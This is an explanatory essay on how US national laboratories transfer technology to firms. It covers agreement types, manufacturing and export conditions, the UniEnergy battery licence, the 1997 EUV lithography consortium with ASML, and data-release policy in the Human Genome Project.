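A firm that wants something from a laboratory usually chooses among four kinds of agreement. Two of these are the strategic partnership project, in which the firm pays the laboratory to do research, and the user agreement, which gives the firm's own scientists time on a machine such as an X-ray source or a supercomputer.

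| | Who pays | Who owns new inventions | How long new data stay protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRADA | Both sides contribute, but the laboratory cannot give the firm money | Negotiated; usually each side owns what its staff invent, and the firm can license the laboratory's share | Up to five years |
| Strategic partnership project | The firm, at full cost | Normally the firm, under a standing patent waiver | Usually for as long as the firm keeps them confidential |
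| User agreement | The firm, at full cost, for private work; machine time is normally free if it will publish | Normally the firm, for what its own staff invent | As above for private work; no protection for work it will publish |
| Licence | The firm, through fees and royalties | The existing owner keeps title to the licensed invention | As the licence provides |

The five-year rule covers only data that were first produced in joint research under a CRADA and would count as a trade secret if a private firm had supplied them. The parties agree on a period of up to five years from the date the data are produced, unless the statute provides otherwise, during which the government can refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for them. The laboratory may still share the data with other Energy Department sites for government work, with a label stating the restrictions and when they expire. The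 time limit does not apply to trade secrets the firm brought to the project.

The five-year secrecy period is a compromise that gives the firm a head start over its rivals and then lets the public ask for the results it helped pay for. Industry has still found the terms attractive enough for very large projects, including the 1997 lithography agreement. But the rule was designed for commercial secrets and suits dangerous ones badly, because a hazardous method is no safer after five years. To keep such a method secret for longer, the government would have to classify it or use export controls.

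Export review is much the same for every kind of agreement. Unless the work is fundamental research under NSDD-189, the operator must check that the transfer complies with export law. It must also warn the firm that sending goods or technical data abroad may require a licence. For classified technology and sensitive nuclear information, the operator needs the approval of the department's contracting officer. The department considers whether commercial use would help or harm national security, and aims to answer within 60 days. For everything else, the operator makes the first check, and the department also grades the operator on how well it transfers technology.

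Operators can also sign agreements for commercialising technology, which a 2018 law required the department to include in its laboratory contracts. Under these agreements, the operator takes on financial and legal risks that the client would normally bear, and in return may charge more than the full cost of the work. The higher charge gives the operator a reason to steer clients away from cheaper agreements, so before work starts each client must sign a statement that it knows about the alternatives and how their costs compare. The operator may not use federal money for the work or give it priority over the department's own projects.

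### From an invention to a company

Suppose a chemist at a laboratory run by a non-profit invents a better battery fluid and wants to start a company to sell it. She reports the invention in writing to the laboratory's patent staff, who have two months to tell the department. The department then has 30 days to say whether the invention falls in a reserved field. If it does not, the non-profit has up to two years to claim title and another year to apply for a patent, or less if someone has already published the idea or put it on sale. If the non-profit misses a deadline, the department can take title.

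The laboratory must then advertise the technology widely, so that companies other than the chemist's hear about it. This "fairness of opportunity" rule does not apply when someone outside the laboratory comes forward with a specific application. The operator needs the contracting officer's approval to give the chemist or her company an exclusive licence if she still works at the laboratory or left within the past two years.

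Laboratory staff who go to a new company may not have to resign at once. Sandia, for example, has an entrepreneurial leave scheme that lets them return within a set period. A young company rarely has much cash, so a laboratory's operator may accept shares in place of some licence fees. Shares give the laboratory a stake in the company's success, but also a reason to be lenient if the company breaks the terms of its licence.

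If a former employee's new company wants a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the laboratory, conflict-of-interest rules apply to her former colleagues. No employee may play a substantial part in negotiating, approving or carrying out the agreement if they or a close relative have a financial interest in the company, or if they are discussing a job there. The contracting officer can make an exception when the interest is too small to matter.

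### Making the product in the United States

The Bayh-Dole Act's manufacturing condition covers only exclusive licences for the American market, so a firm that has a non-exclusive licence or sells only abroad can manufacture anywhere. The Department of Energy tightened patent terms for some energy technologies in a 2013 determination. In June 2021 it went much further, declaring that exceptional circumstances justified stricter manufacturing terms across its science and energy programmes (Department of Energy, 2021). In a letter quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Technology Made in China*, the department blamed "inadequate safeguards" in the existing preference and a "hypercompetitive race" in critical technologies.

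Under the new terms, anyone who uses a covered invention to make a product must manufacture that product substantially in the United States, whatever kind of licence they hold and wherever they sell. The obligation passes to every later licensee and buyer of the patent. A company that comes under new control must tell the department within six months. A firm can get a waiver if it shows with figures that American manufacture is not commercially feasible, and if the waiver would serve the public interest. The department can take a patent without compensation if its owner breaks the terms, and a licence becomes void if the licensee breaks them.

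The department extended the policy over the next few years. By May 2023 a patent waiver applied the same condition to large companies, according to terms published by USCAR, the American carmakers' joint research body. The department's standard laboratory clauses of December 2024 also include the condition, but they exempt software that a laboratory releases under an open-source licence, which anyone in any country can download. A laboratory can release such software if the programme that paid for it does not object within two weeks, although any outside partner may also have to agree.

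University licensing managers strongly opposed the change. Their association, AUTM (2022), argued that it would "dramatically inhibit" commercialisation. In IPWatchdog's *More DOE Bureaucracy Equals Less Innovation* (2023), the head of the Bayh-Dole Coalition complained that the department had attached the clause to funding agreements in late 2020 without consulting the people who negotiate licences. He preferred the older approach, which treated a product made abroad that earned royalties at home as better than no product. The objection is strongest when only one manufacturer is interested in an invention, because that firm may not wait for a waiver if it has other options. The department relies largely on examples of inventions that went abroad, the best known of which came from one of its own laboratories.

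### UniEnergy and the vanadium battery

Gary Yang and Liyu Li were scientists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a Washington state lab run by the non-profit Battelle Memorial Institute. Their team used Energy Department money to improve the vanadium flow battery, which stores electricity in tanks of liquid. A new mix of acids roughly doubled the energy the liquid could hold, and Battelle patented the mix in 2010.

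Yang left to found UniEnergy Technologies, and in 2012 the company obtained a "semi-exclusive" licence, one of at most three. According to Cascade PBS (2022), its majority owner was a Chinese businessman, Yanhui Liu, whose companies in China would supply the liquid and other parts. Yang thought this made sense because he knew the chemistry but not how to build a complete battery, and China already had the suppliers.

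For some years the company looked like a success. The laboratory won a technology transfer award for licensing the battery, and in March 2017 UniEnergy installed a large version at a utility substation in Everett. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Battery Based on PNNL Tech Given EPA Green Chemistry Award* (2017) announced that the Environmental Protection Agency had given the company and the laboratory a green chemistry award.

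Despite its awards, UniEnergy struggled to pay for materials. In 2016 it sublicensed the technology to Dalian Rongke Power, a Chinese manufacturer, with the laboratory's approval. It defaulted on a loan in 2020, and the lender sold its assets, including the licence, to Vanadis Power, a Dutch firm. The laboratory approved that transfer too. Meanwhile, American companies were trying to get a licence to make the batteries, according to NWPB's *The U.S. Made A Breakthrough Battery Discovery*. The laboratory offered the third and last semi-exclusive licence in March 2022.

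That summer the broadcaster NPR sent the department written questions about how the technology had reached China. The department then ended Rongke's licence, Michigan Public (2022) reported, and the laboratory ended Vanadis's. *DOE*, an E&E News article by Storrow (2022), describes the internal review that followed. The investigators blamed staff turnover and poor records at the laboratory, and found that it had repeatedly excused UniEnergy from its obligations "despite years of apparent non-compliance". They judged the 2016 sublicence consistent with government policy at the time. They thought the laboratory probably had good grounds to refuse the transfer to Vanadis, although a refusal might have led to a legal challenge. UniEnergy had also pledged the licence as security for its loan, which made the licence harder to cancel.

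Stricter manufacturing terms would have given the laboratory a clearer reason to refuse the sublicence, but the 2021 rule does not apply to earlier licences. The rule also would not have fixed the main failure, which was that nobody monitored the licensee. A department official told Storrow that the case was unusual, but admitted that the department did not know whether other laboratories had the same problem.

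The licences were also ended too late to keep the technology in the United States. The chemistry was already public in the patent, and Rongke had spent years building batteries. But the country may not have lost an industry. Vanadium batteries were losing to cheaper lithium-ion ones, and UniEnergy's American pilot projects had floundered. A ban on Chinese manufacture might only have ended the company sooner.

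### Whether the laboratories' inventions reach the market

In *Reinventing Public R&D* (2001), the economists Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner used patent records and fieldwork to study the Department of Energy's laboratories. After the reforms of the 1980s, the laboratories' patenting rose to roughly the universities' rate per dollar of research. Patent quality, measured by citations in later patents, held steady or improved. Laboratories run by universities did better than others. These findings suggest that the reforms worked, but they do not show how much of the gain came from letting operators own inventions, because cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) and the duty to commercialise were introduced in the same decade.

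James Adams, Eric Chiang and Jeffrey Jensen found in *The Influence of Federal Laboratory R&D on Industrial Research* (2003) that industrial laboratories with CRADAs patented more and spent more of their own money on research, while other kinds of contact with federal laboratories had little such effect. Firms that already planned to expand their research may have been more likely to sign a CRADA, so the agreements may explain only part of the difference. GAO reported in 2009 that the department could not tell how effective its laboratories were at transferring technology, because it lacked department-wide goals and reliable data.

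Critics say that the public pays twice, first for the research and then for the product. The government largely avoids this because it has a free licence for its own use of the invention, but the patent's owner can charge other buyers as much as they will pay. Defenders reply that the laboratory usually pays only for the early work, and that a company must still spend its own money to turn a patent into a product. That reply is convincing for the battery, which needed a factory and a supply chain, but weaker for software that a laboratory has nearly finished.

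Another complaint is that the system favours insiders. An inventor who leaves to start a company knows the technology, the staff and the people who grant licences, while other firms may hear of the opportunity late. The department can reasonably answer that the inventor is often the person most able to make the technology work. Each laboratory must have an ombudsman to hear such complaints, but this is normally a senior member of its own staff. The contracting officer's approval is meant to catch abuses, but the UniEnergy case suggests that the years after a licence is granted need at least as much attention.

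Firms also complain that agreements take too long. The contracting officer has 30 days to approve, reject or ask for changes to a proposed CRADA, on top of the time the parties spend negotiating ownership and liability. To speed things up, the department can approve a standard description of routine work in advance, and it aims to review agreements for commercialising technology within ten business days. But faster approval leaves officials less time to ask who owns the firm and where it plans to manufacture.

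## The extreme ultraviolet lithography agreement of 1997

Both questions came up in 1997 over the largest private investment yet in an Energy Department CRADA. Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories agreed to develop a new way of printing computer chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. EUV LLC, a consortium that Intel had set up with fellow chipmakers Motorola and AMD, agreed to pay for the work. *National Technology Policy in Global Markets* (2017), a scholarly study of the agreement, counts it among the most ambitious CRADAs up to that time. Chipmakers now use the technology to print the most advanced chips, but only one company, which is Dutch, sells the machines.

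### What the laboratories already knew

Chipmakers print a circuit by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals, and they repeat the step dozens of times. Light cannot form an image much smaller than its own wavelength, so smaller circuits need shorter wavelengths. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth the wavelength of the best lasers chipmakers used before it. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with almost perfectly smooth mirrors. Today's machines make the light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024).

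*Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998) traces the laboratories' EUV work to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme of the 1980s. In 1988 scientists from Livermore's laser fusion programme proposed an EUV printing system, drawing on the work of Hiroo Kinoshita at the Japanese telephone company NTT. Sandia and AT&T's Bell Laboratories then built one that used light from a laser-heated plasma.

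By 1997 the laboratories had shown that the idea worked, but nobody had a machine fit for a factory. The Energy Department had stopped funding the programme because of budget cuts, and Intel was paying to keep the researchers together. At the announcement that September, Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore said the work would otherwise have "fallen off the laboratory's plate".

### The terms

The consortium committed $250 million over three years. Energy Secretary Federico Peña said in Intel's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Conference Call* (1997) that $130 million would cover the laboratories' costs and $120 million would be in materials, equipment and the firms' own staff. Some reports, including Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997), instead described the whole sum as a payment to the laboratories. Sandia and Livermore each took 45 per cent of the laboratories'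 money, and Berkeley took 10 per cent. Other American firms could join for at least $5 million.

In return, the consortium got exclusive rights to use the intellectual property for EUV lithography. Rights for other uses went back to the laboratories. If the researchers invented a mirror coating that also suited telescopes, for example, the consortium would decide who could use it to print chips, and the laboratories could license it to telescope makers. Richard Freeman, who negotiated for the laboratories, called this a compromise. He expected about 100 full-time researchers to invent many things that had nothing to do with chips.

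Accounts of the consortium's rights differ slightly. VerWey writes that Intel gained the rights to all the EUV intellectual property the project generated, whereas Freeman spoke only of exclusive use. Under either account, the consortium could choose who built the machines. The government kept a free licence for defence uses, and the department's model CRADA gave the government a march-in right.

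The consortium's members wanted to buy EUV machines rather than make them, so they planned to license the technology to toolmakers. *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question*, a 1997 trade commentary by Dunn, says a licensed toolmaker would have to deliver its first machines only to members. *Foreign Participation in US-Funded R&D* (Borrus, 1998) explains that members would also get discounts on their own purchases and royalties on machine sales. Intel could therefore get the machines before its rivals and then earn money when those rivals bought them.

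The Energy Department's policy was to prefer partners that would manufacture substantially in the United States, but it could accept other benefits, such as American jobs or investment. For this project, Peña said that any foreign company would have to manufacture in the United States "in the first two years of the program". That was a weak condition. Moore did not expect chipmakers to need the machines until about 2002, so a period that began in 1997 would end before anyone had machines to manufacture. If it began with the first sales, a company could still move production abroad two years later.

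### Why Nikon and Canon stayed out

The consortium needed an experienced toolmaker, and most experienced toolmakers were foreign. Schacht and McLoughlin put Nikon's share of the world market at 50 per cent, Canon's at 29 per cent and that of the Dutch firm ASM Lithography (now ASML) at 10 per cent. American firms together had less than 10 per cent. Intel invited all three foreign companies, according to Government Executive (1997). Intel executives told Physics Today (1997) that working with established toolmakers would bring the technology into commercial use quickly. Dunn thought the chipmakers would buy from any vendor that delivered on time, wherever it was based.

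Arthur Zafiropoulo, head of the California toolmaker Ultratech Stepper, led the opposition. He warned that giving the work to foreign firms would eventually destroy the American lithography business, and proposed a separate American company to build a prototype. The Commerce Department held a forum on a similar idea, a consortium of American companies for the next generation of machines.

On 9 October 1997 four House Democrats sent Peña 23 questions about the deal. They feared that American companies were "completely unprotected" and accused the department of rushing to save laboratory jobs, according to AIP's *Congressional Challenge to DOE/Intel CRADA; DOE Hearing* (1997). At an oversight hearing the same day, one of the four, Ron Klink, portrayed the agreement as a giveaway. Other committee members asked Martha Krebs, head of the department's Office of Energy Research, who was responsible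 for it, and she replied that she was not. Victor Reis, head of the department's defence programmes, later assured Congress that foreign researchers would not have access to the laboratories.

Intel's supporters argued that the firms were paying for the research and should be free to choose the best toolmaker. They also thought the manufacturing condition and existing export controls protected the public well enough. The first argument is only partly convincing, because taxpayers had paid for the earlier research that made the technology worth buying. But the department had stopped paying for the work, and neither Congress nor Ultratech had offered to replace Intel's money.

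Nikon withdrew to avoid a political fight, according to Physics Today's *Political Currents in EUV Technology* (1998). A former head of the consortium later wrote that the US government would have prevented it from licensing any Japanese supplier. Both accounts may be true, since Nikon had little reason to fight for a licence that the government would block. Canon stayed out too. The consortium licensed two American toolmakers, Silicon Valley Group (SVG) and Ultratech.

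### What ASML promised

Chipmakers did not want to depend on one supplier, and SVG was small. Borrus, who co-directed a Berkeley research group on the international economy, argued for admitting ASML as a second supplier. It was good at processing wafers quickly, it would weaken Nikon and Canon's hold on the market, and its home country was open to American firms. But ASML did little in the United States beyond sales and service, so Borrus wanted it to commit to American production in return. SVG did not object as long as both companies competed on similar terms.

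The Energy Department approved ASML's participation in February 1999, and ASML signed its contract that June. According to VerWey, the company promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, buy 55 per cent of the components for its commercial EUV machines from American suppliers, and share technology from a European research programme it led. Ernest Moniz, the Under Secretary of Energy, said the factory would supply all of ASML's American sales and that ASML would also open an American research centre. But he said the promise applied only "if the EUV technology proves viable", according to the trade newspaper EE Times, as quoted by usrnm (2025) in the forum thread *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools*.

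EUV proved viable, but ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands, including those it sells to Intel. The Commerce Department describes ASML's site in Wilton, Connecticut, as a research and manufacturing centre with more than 2,000 employees. That roughly meets the promise of a research centre, but not the promise of a factory to supply every American customer. The department does not appear to have published any check on the 55 per cent promise or penalised ASML over the factory. By the time ASML had a commercial machine to build, the consortium had been closed for years and officials had little left to withhold.

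### The purchase of Silicon Valley Group

In October 2000 ASML offered to buy SVG for $1.6 billion in shares. Intel supported the sale because it did not trust SVG to deliver an EUV machine. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, delayed the deal for months. It was especially concerned about Tinsley Laboratories, an SVG subsidiary that polished lenses and mirrors.

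ASML agreed to try in good faith to sell Tinsley within six months, or else run it under restrictions, according to ASML's *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval to proceed* (2001). It also agreed to maintain operations in the United States. Its chief executive said many of the terms matched what ASML already wanted to do.

ASML already had access to the EUV research through its own contract, so its purchase of SVG mainly affected competition. ASML became the world's largest lithography company and gained SVG's relationship with Intel, and the United States lost its last major lithography toolmaker. Borrus had expected the American economy to benefit even if only one of the two firms survived, because ASML would manufacture in the United States. The purchase made ASML's promises to manufacture there more important, but the government's main concern when it reviewed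 the purchase was lens polishing.

### Who gained from the agreement

The research went well, and in April 2001 the laboratories and the consortium unveiled a prototype at Sandia's California site. Private industry had paid for all the research since 1997, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-making Machine*. Intel announced that the consortium was working with more than 40 U.S.-based suppliers.

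Turning the prototype into a product took far longer than planned. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006 and its first production machine in 2013, and the first consumer devices with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019. In 2012 ASML needed more money, so it sold shares to its main customers. Intel committed $4 billion, and its rivals Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each.

The delay made the members' priority almost worthless. The consortium closed in 2004, and Samsung received ASML's first preproduction machine in 2010. Samsung and TSMC were the first to sell chips made with EUV. Intel, which had been the consortium's most committed member, did not use EUV in large-scale production until 2023, partly because of its own manufacturing problems.

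Critics of the agreement were right that it would not save American toolmakers, but keeping ASML out probably would not have saved them either. Canon had given up on EUV by 2009 and Nikon gave up in 2011, although both were much larger than SVG. An American firm would have had to sustain more than a decade of spending before selling a production machine. VerWey concludes that stronger protection would have slowed development and hurt Intel.

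The exclusion of Japanese firms may also have helped to create today's monopoly. The consortium's former head thought the exclusion had prevented strong competition, but Nikon and Canon had other problems. Nikon spent years on a rival electron-beam method, and Canon first invested in X-rays. In 2003 Intel bought $90 million of Nikon bonds, partly to encourage Nikon's work on EUV. Membership in 1997 might have given Nikon a better start, but it would not have guaranteed a second supplier.

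### How the United States gained control over exports

Events in 2018 and 2019 suggest that ASML's machines did not contain enough American content to fall under US export law, although VerWey argues that the company's promise about American components ensured that they did. A foreign-made product generally falls under that law if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. When ASML planned to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, the US government had "no way to block the sale directly", according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment*.

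That is hard to reconcile with a machine whose components were 55 per cent American. ASML may not have kept the promise, or the two percentages may have measured different things, because export law goes by the value of parts and counts only some of them. Either way, the promise did not give the United States control when it wanted it.

American officials therefore lobbied the Dutch government, which had its own power to license the machines. American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts several times, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister to stop the sale. Van Gerven's 2020 article *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure* reported that the Dutch did not renew the export licence. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship EUV machines to Chinese customers, according to teiss' *Dutch government retakes export control over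 two ASML tools from US*.

The United States has since extended its own law by removing the 25 per cent threshold for certain older but still advanced lithography machines, so even a small amount of American content can bring a foreign machine under US control. The rule exempts machines that the exporting country already controls. In 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for two such models, and ASML cited this exemption in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*.

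The 1997 agreement explains only a small part of this power. Patents filed during the original research have largely expired, and a patent licence is a weak substitute for an export control. Much of the important American content is in the light source, which comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML agreed to buy in 2012. The consortium had originally relied on another American firm, TRW, but TRW's new owner abandoned the work and gave its EUV patents and know-how to a university. Intel helped keep Cymer going with a $20 million investment. That commercial decision did more for later American influence than the manufacturing terms of 1997.

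The agreement helped place the leading toolmaker in a closely allied country that Washington could persuade. But VerWey notes that the officials who kept Japanese firms out and attached conditions to ASML's entry were responding to political pressure over taxpayers' money. They were not planning to keep the technology from China.

These controls have limits. The encyclopaedia article *Extreme ultraviolet lithography* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that China had developed a prototype EUV machine. Gerstl's *ASML Reportedly Delivers Chip Machinery to China* reports that in 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that some of the company's most advanced technology had allegedly reached China despite the ban, and that ASML denies this.

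## The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project produced almost no militarily sensitive results, but its members argued about access for most of a decade. The project ran from 1990 to 2003 and worked out the sequence of human DNA, which is the order of its roughly three billion chemical units, or bases. A gene is a stretch of DNA that contains instructions for making a protein. Because a gene can lead to a drug or a diagnostic test, companies wanted to control genes before anyone knew what most of them did.

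The contractors were mostly universities and non-profit institutes working under grants. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing. The Department of Energy also ran sequencing centres, and laboratories in Germany, France, Japan and later China took part.

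### The government's patents on gene fragments

The trouble began in a government laboratory, where Craig Venter, a biologist at NIH, had a fast way to find genes active in the brain. His team copied the messenger molecules that active genes produce and read a short piece of each copy, typically 150 to 400 bases. These pieces, known as expressed sequence tags, were long enough to identify a gene but usually revealed little about its function.

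In June 1991 NIH applied to patent 351 of these fragments, along with the complete gene around each one, according to *Recent Developments in Health Law*. *Controversy Mounts Over Gene Patenting Policy* (Veggeberg, 1992) reported that the total was 2,722 by the following April. A further application brought it to about 6,800.

NIH's technology transfer office had a serious argument for filing. If the agency published the fragments without patenting them, it would have no exclusive licence to offer, and a drug company might not spend money on a gene that its rivals could use too. Congress had passed the Bayh-Dole Act for the same reason. But NIH was claiming whole genes that it had not sequenced and did not understand. James Watson, who was running NIH's part of the genome project at the time, thought a scientist who worked out a full gene could be "blocked by someone who didn't know what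 they had done", as he later told BioWorld.

The applications also made other countries more secretive. Britain's Medical Research Council decided to file defensive patents on its own fragments for as long as NIH's were pending. Its resource centre temporarily stopped giving scientists and companies access to data on those fragments.

The US patent office rejected the claims in 1992. BioWorld reported that Bernadine Healy, the NIH director, told a Senate committee that the examiners had asked whether the fragments were new, useful and non-obvious, and that the fragments had apparently failed all three tests. Watson had already resigned after clashing with Healy over the patents. Healy's successor, Harold Varmus, took advice from two patent scholars and dropped the applications in February 1994.

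### Publishing to block patents

Private companies were still filing for patents. Venter had left NIH to run a non-profit institute, and some of the institute's results were covered by patent rights held by the company Human Genome Sciences, which sold exclusive rights for some uses to the drug maker SmithKline Beecham. Merck, another drug maker, worried that it would soon need permission from several patent owners to work on a single disease.

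Merck responded by paying for the same kind of data and giving it away. In 1994 it announced the Merck Gene Index, under which Robert Waterston's laboratory at Washington University in St Louis sequenced gene fragments and put the sequences in GenBank, NIH's public database, within 48 hours. Merck got no early access. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences.

This tactic is called defensive publication. Patent offices will not grant a patent on something already public, so publishing a result first can stop others from patenting it. The publisher also gives up its own chance of a patent, which made sense for Merck because it expected to earn money from drugs rather than from gene fragments. The releases also made its competitors less secretive. Venter wanted to publish his institute's fragments sooner than Human Genome Sciences wanted, and he could now argue that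 similar sequences were already public. The two organisations separated in 1997, and his institute gave up $38 million in payments.

Ten large drug companies and the Wellcome Trust repeated the tactic in 1999 by founding the SNP Consortium. It looked for single-base differences between people's DNA, which help scientists trace the genes behind common diseases. The consortium filed patent applications to prove the date of each discovery, but published its findings and never took out the patents. Like Merck, its members had decided they would gain more from a shared map than from owning parts of it.

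### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the genome project's move from mapping human DNA to sequencing it in bulk. A 1992 US policy gave laboratories six months to release their data. Waterston and John Sulston, who ran the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, proposed daily release instead. They had worked together on the genome of a tiny worm, in a field where researchers routinely shared unpublished data.

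The resulting Bermuda Principles applied to all human sequence from large centres "funded for the public good", in the words of the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*. A sequencing machine reads DNA in short pieces, which software joins into longer ones. Centres were to release any joined piece of more than 1,000 bases as soon as possible, and some would do so automatically every day. Finished sequence was to go to the public databases immediately. Guyer's official summary, *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence*, gave a 24-hour limit for releasing unfinished pieces. In 1997 the group raised the minimum length to 2,000 bases.

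The stated purpose was to stop the big centres from gaining "a privileged position in the exploitation and control" of the sequence. Daily release would also show which laboratories were keeping up, and keep two of them from sequencing the same region. Another aim was to prevent patenting, although the published principles did not mention it. Francis Collins, who had taken over NIH's genome programme from Watson, wrote in his notes of the meeting: "No patenting of genomic sequence & fundamental info".

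Maynard Olson, a leading American geneticist, boycotted the meeting. He favoured open data and did not want to patent sequences, but he thought a laboratory needed more than a day to check that its machine was working properly. Venter and his colleague Mark Adams made a similar complaint in *Science*, arguing that nightly release might suit a few big centres but not every laboratory. Sulston replied that the daily data were clearly labelled as a preview, which people could ignore. His reply answers most of the objection about quality. It is less help to a small laboratory that hopes to analyse its own results first, since a larger one could download them the next morning.

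### Release as a condition of funding

The principles agreed by a show of hands in Bermuda were not binding, so the funders wrote them into their grants. The Wellcome Trust did this quickly. NIH had a legal problem, because the Bayh-Dole Act let its grantees own and patent their inventions. On 9 April 1996 its genome institute therefore regulated publication rather than ownership. NHGRI (1996) made rapid release to public databases a condition of the award, but acknowledged that grantees could still apply for patents if further experiments showed what a sequence was useful for. It called raw sequence "an inappropriate material for patent filing", promised to watch for attempts to patent large blocks of it, and threatened to invoke the Act's exceptional-circumstances clause if the approach failed.

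NIH never had to carry out the threat. Grantees seem not to have sought patents on raw sequence, though the project's laboratories did patent genes whose function they had worked out. American law made these patents easier to get by giving inventors a year after publication to file. Most other countries gave no such period, so a German or Japanese laboratory that followed the Bermuda Principles could lose even a well-founded patent as soon as it released its data.

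The German research ministry's plan, by contrast, let laboratories keep data confidential for up to six months and then gave a group of companies, including Bayer, BASF and Hoechst, three months of privileged access. In return the companies paid for a patenting and licensing agency, but not for any sequencing. In March 1997 Collins and Aristides Patrinos, his counterpart at the Energy Department, warned the ministry that with such restrictions Germany was "not, in fact, participating in the Human Genome Project". André Rosenthal, one of the leading German sequencers, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish at once.

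The ministry gave way and exempted its human sequencing laboratories by 1998. It later said it could not trace any patent to the companies' head start. Japan also let its main sequencing group follow the principles, without formally changing its rules. China had to accept daily release before it could join in 1999.

Laboratories in the project had to announce which regions of the genome they meant to sequence. From 1997 they could claim only about three times as much as they had released in the previous year, so a laboratory that held back data would soon have to claim less. Elbert Branscomb, who directed the Energy Department's sequencing institute, described the system as "punishment by public humiliation". Even so, some centres were still releasing data only every quarter in 1997. Funders could accept some delay as long as nobody used it to take ownership of the sequences.

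### A supplier that became a competitor

In May 1998 Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome within three years and at much lower cost than the public project. Perkin-Elmer's Applied Biosystems division had just unveiled a sequencing machine that could run around the clock. Celera would use these machines, which the division would also sell to other buyers.

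To compete with Celera, the public project had to buy sequencing machines from Celera's parent company. The project's leaders moved their target for a finished genome from 2005 to 2003, added a rough draft for 2001, and concentrated the work in five large centres. The supplier was in a strong position, but it did not need privileged access to the project's results, because the Bermuda Principles gave Celera the same daily data as everyone else. Celera combined that data with its own, which the public project could not see.

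The Energy Department considered a collaboration with Celera in 1998, but the plan collapsed when the Wellcome Trust's leaders found out. Some in Congress questioned whether taxpayers should keep paying for work a company had offered to do. Venter promised to release Celera's data every quarter and suggested that the public project could sequence the mouse instead.

Collins told a House committee in June 1998 that Celera's promise of quarterly releases was not binding, and that its managers or shareholders might one day decide against "giving this all away". He was right to worry, because Celera never made the releases. Congress kept funding the public project. The argument made the two sides look further apart on patents than they were. Venter said Celera would patent only a small number of genes it had studied in detail, and the Bermuda Principles also allowed American laboratories to patent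 such genes.

In March 2000, President Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair issued a statement supporting the quick release of raw sequence data. Many investors misread it as an attack on all gene patents, and the NASDAQ biotechnology index suffered its second-largest daily loss to that point.

### Celera's terms and the 2001 publication

The public project and Celera announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them a day apart in February 2001, the public project in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*. Scientists who published a sequence normally had to put it in a public database. *Science* let Celera keep the data on its own website as long as academic and non-profit researchers had free access and could patent whatever they discovered with it, without owing Celera anything.

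Celera limited free access to its data. Most users needed an expensive subscription to get more than a million bases, a tiny fraction of the genome. Companies had to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery they made with the data. Celera controlled use of the data through these contracts, so it did not need a patent on each gene.

The two sides also argued in print for years about how much Celera's draft relied on the public data. Eric Lander, who led one of the five large public centres, was especially critical. Celera had broken no law, because anyone could use data in the public domain. But the public project had no way to require anything in return, such as access to the combined sequence. Its scientists lost some of the credit, but there was very little harm to the public because the public sequence was still free.

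The main arrangements for releasing data differed widely:

| Arrangement | Who had the data first | When others could use them |
|---|---|---|
| US policy of 1992 | The laboratory | Within six months |
| Merck Gene Index | Nobody outside the laboratory | Within 48 hours |
| Bermuda Principles | Nobody outside the laboratory | Within 24 hours, for unfinished sequence |
| German programme before the change | The laboratory, then a group of companies | After up to nine months |
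| Celera | Celera and a few early subscribers | From 2001 on Celera's terms; freely by 2003, once the public project had sequenced the same genes |

### What two years of control did to research

Celera's terms covered some genes and not others, which created an unusual natural experiment. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams used it to measure whether control over a result discourages later work. She identified 1,682 genes, about 6 per cent of those known, that were in Celera's 2001 draft but not yet in the public data. The public project had sequenced all of them by 2003, at which point Celera's terms stopped mattering. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers linking it to a human trait or disease, and checked whether a laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it.

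She compared the Celera genes with genes that the public project had sequenced in the same year. By 2009 the Celera genes averaged 1.2 papers each, against 2.1 for the public project's genes. About 3 per cent of the Celera genes were used in a test, compared with 5.4 per cent of the public project's.

These averages could be misleading if the public project had sequenced the most promising genes first. Williams therefore followed the same genes over time, to see whether research increased once Celera's control ended, and compared Celera genes that became public early with those that became public late. Earlier signs of a gene's value did not predict when the public project would sequence it, so the timing was close to accidental. Across her tests, Celera's control reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent.

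The size of the effect is surprising because everyone knew the control would be short, and a company could have waited two years and paid nothing. Perhaps scientists who chose other genes in 2001 kept working on them. That such brief control had so large an effect is a reason for caution about the five-year protection that US national laboratories offer their partners, although a protected result such as a battery recipe has far fewer potential users than a gene.

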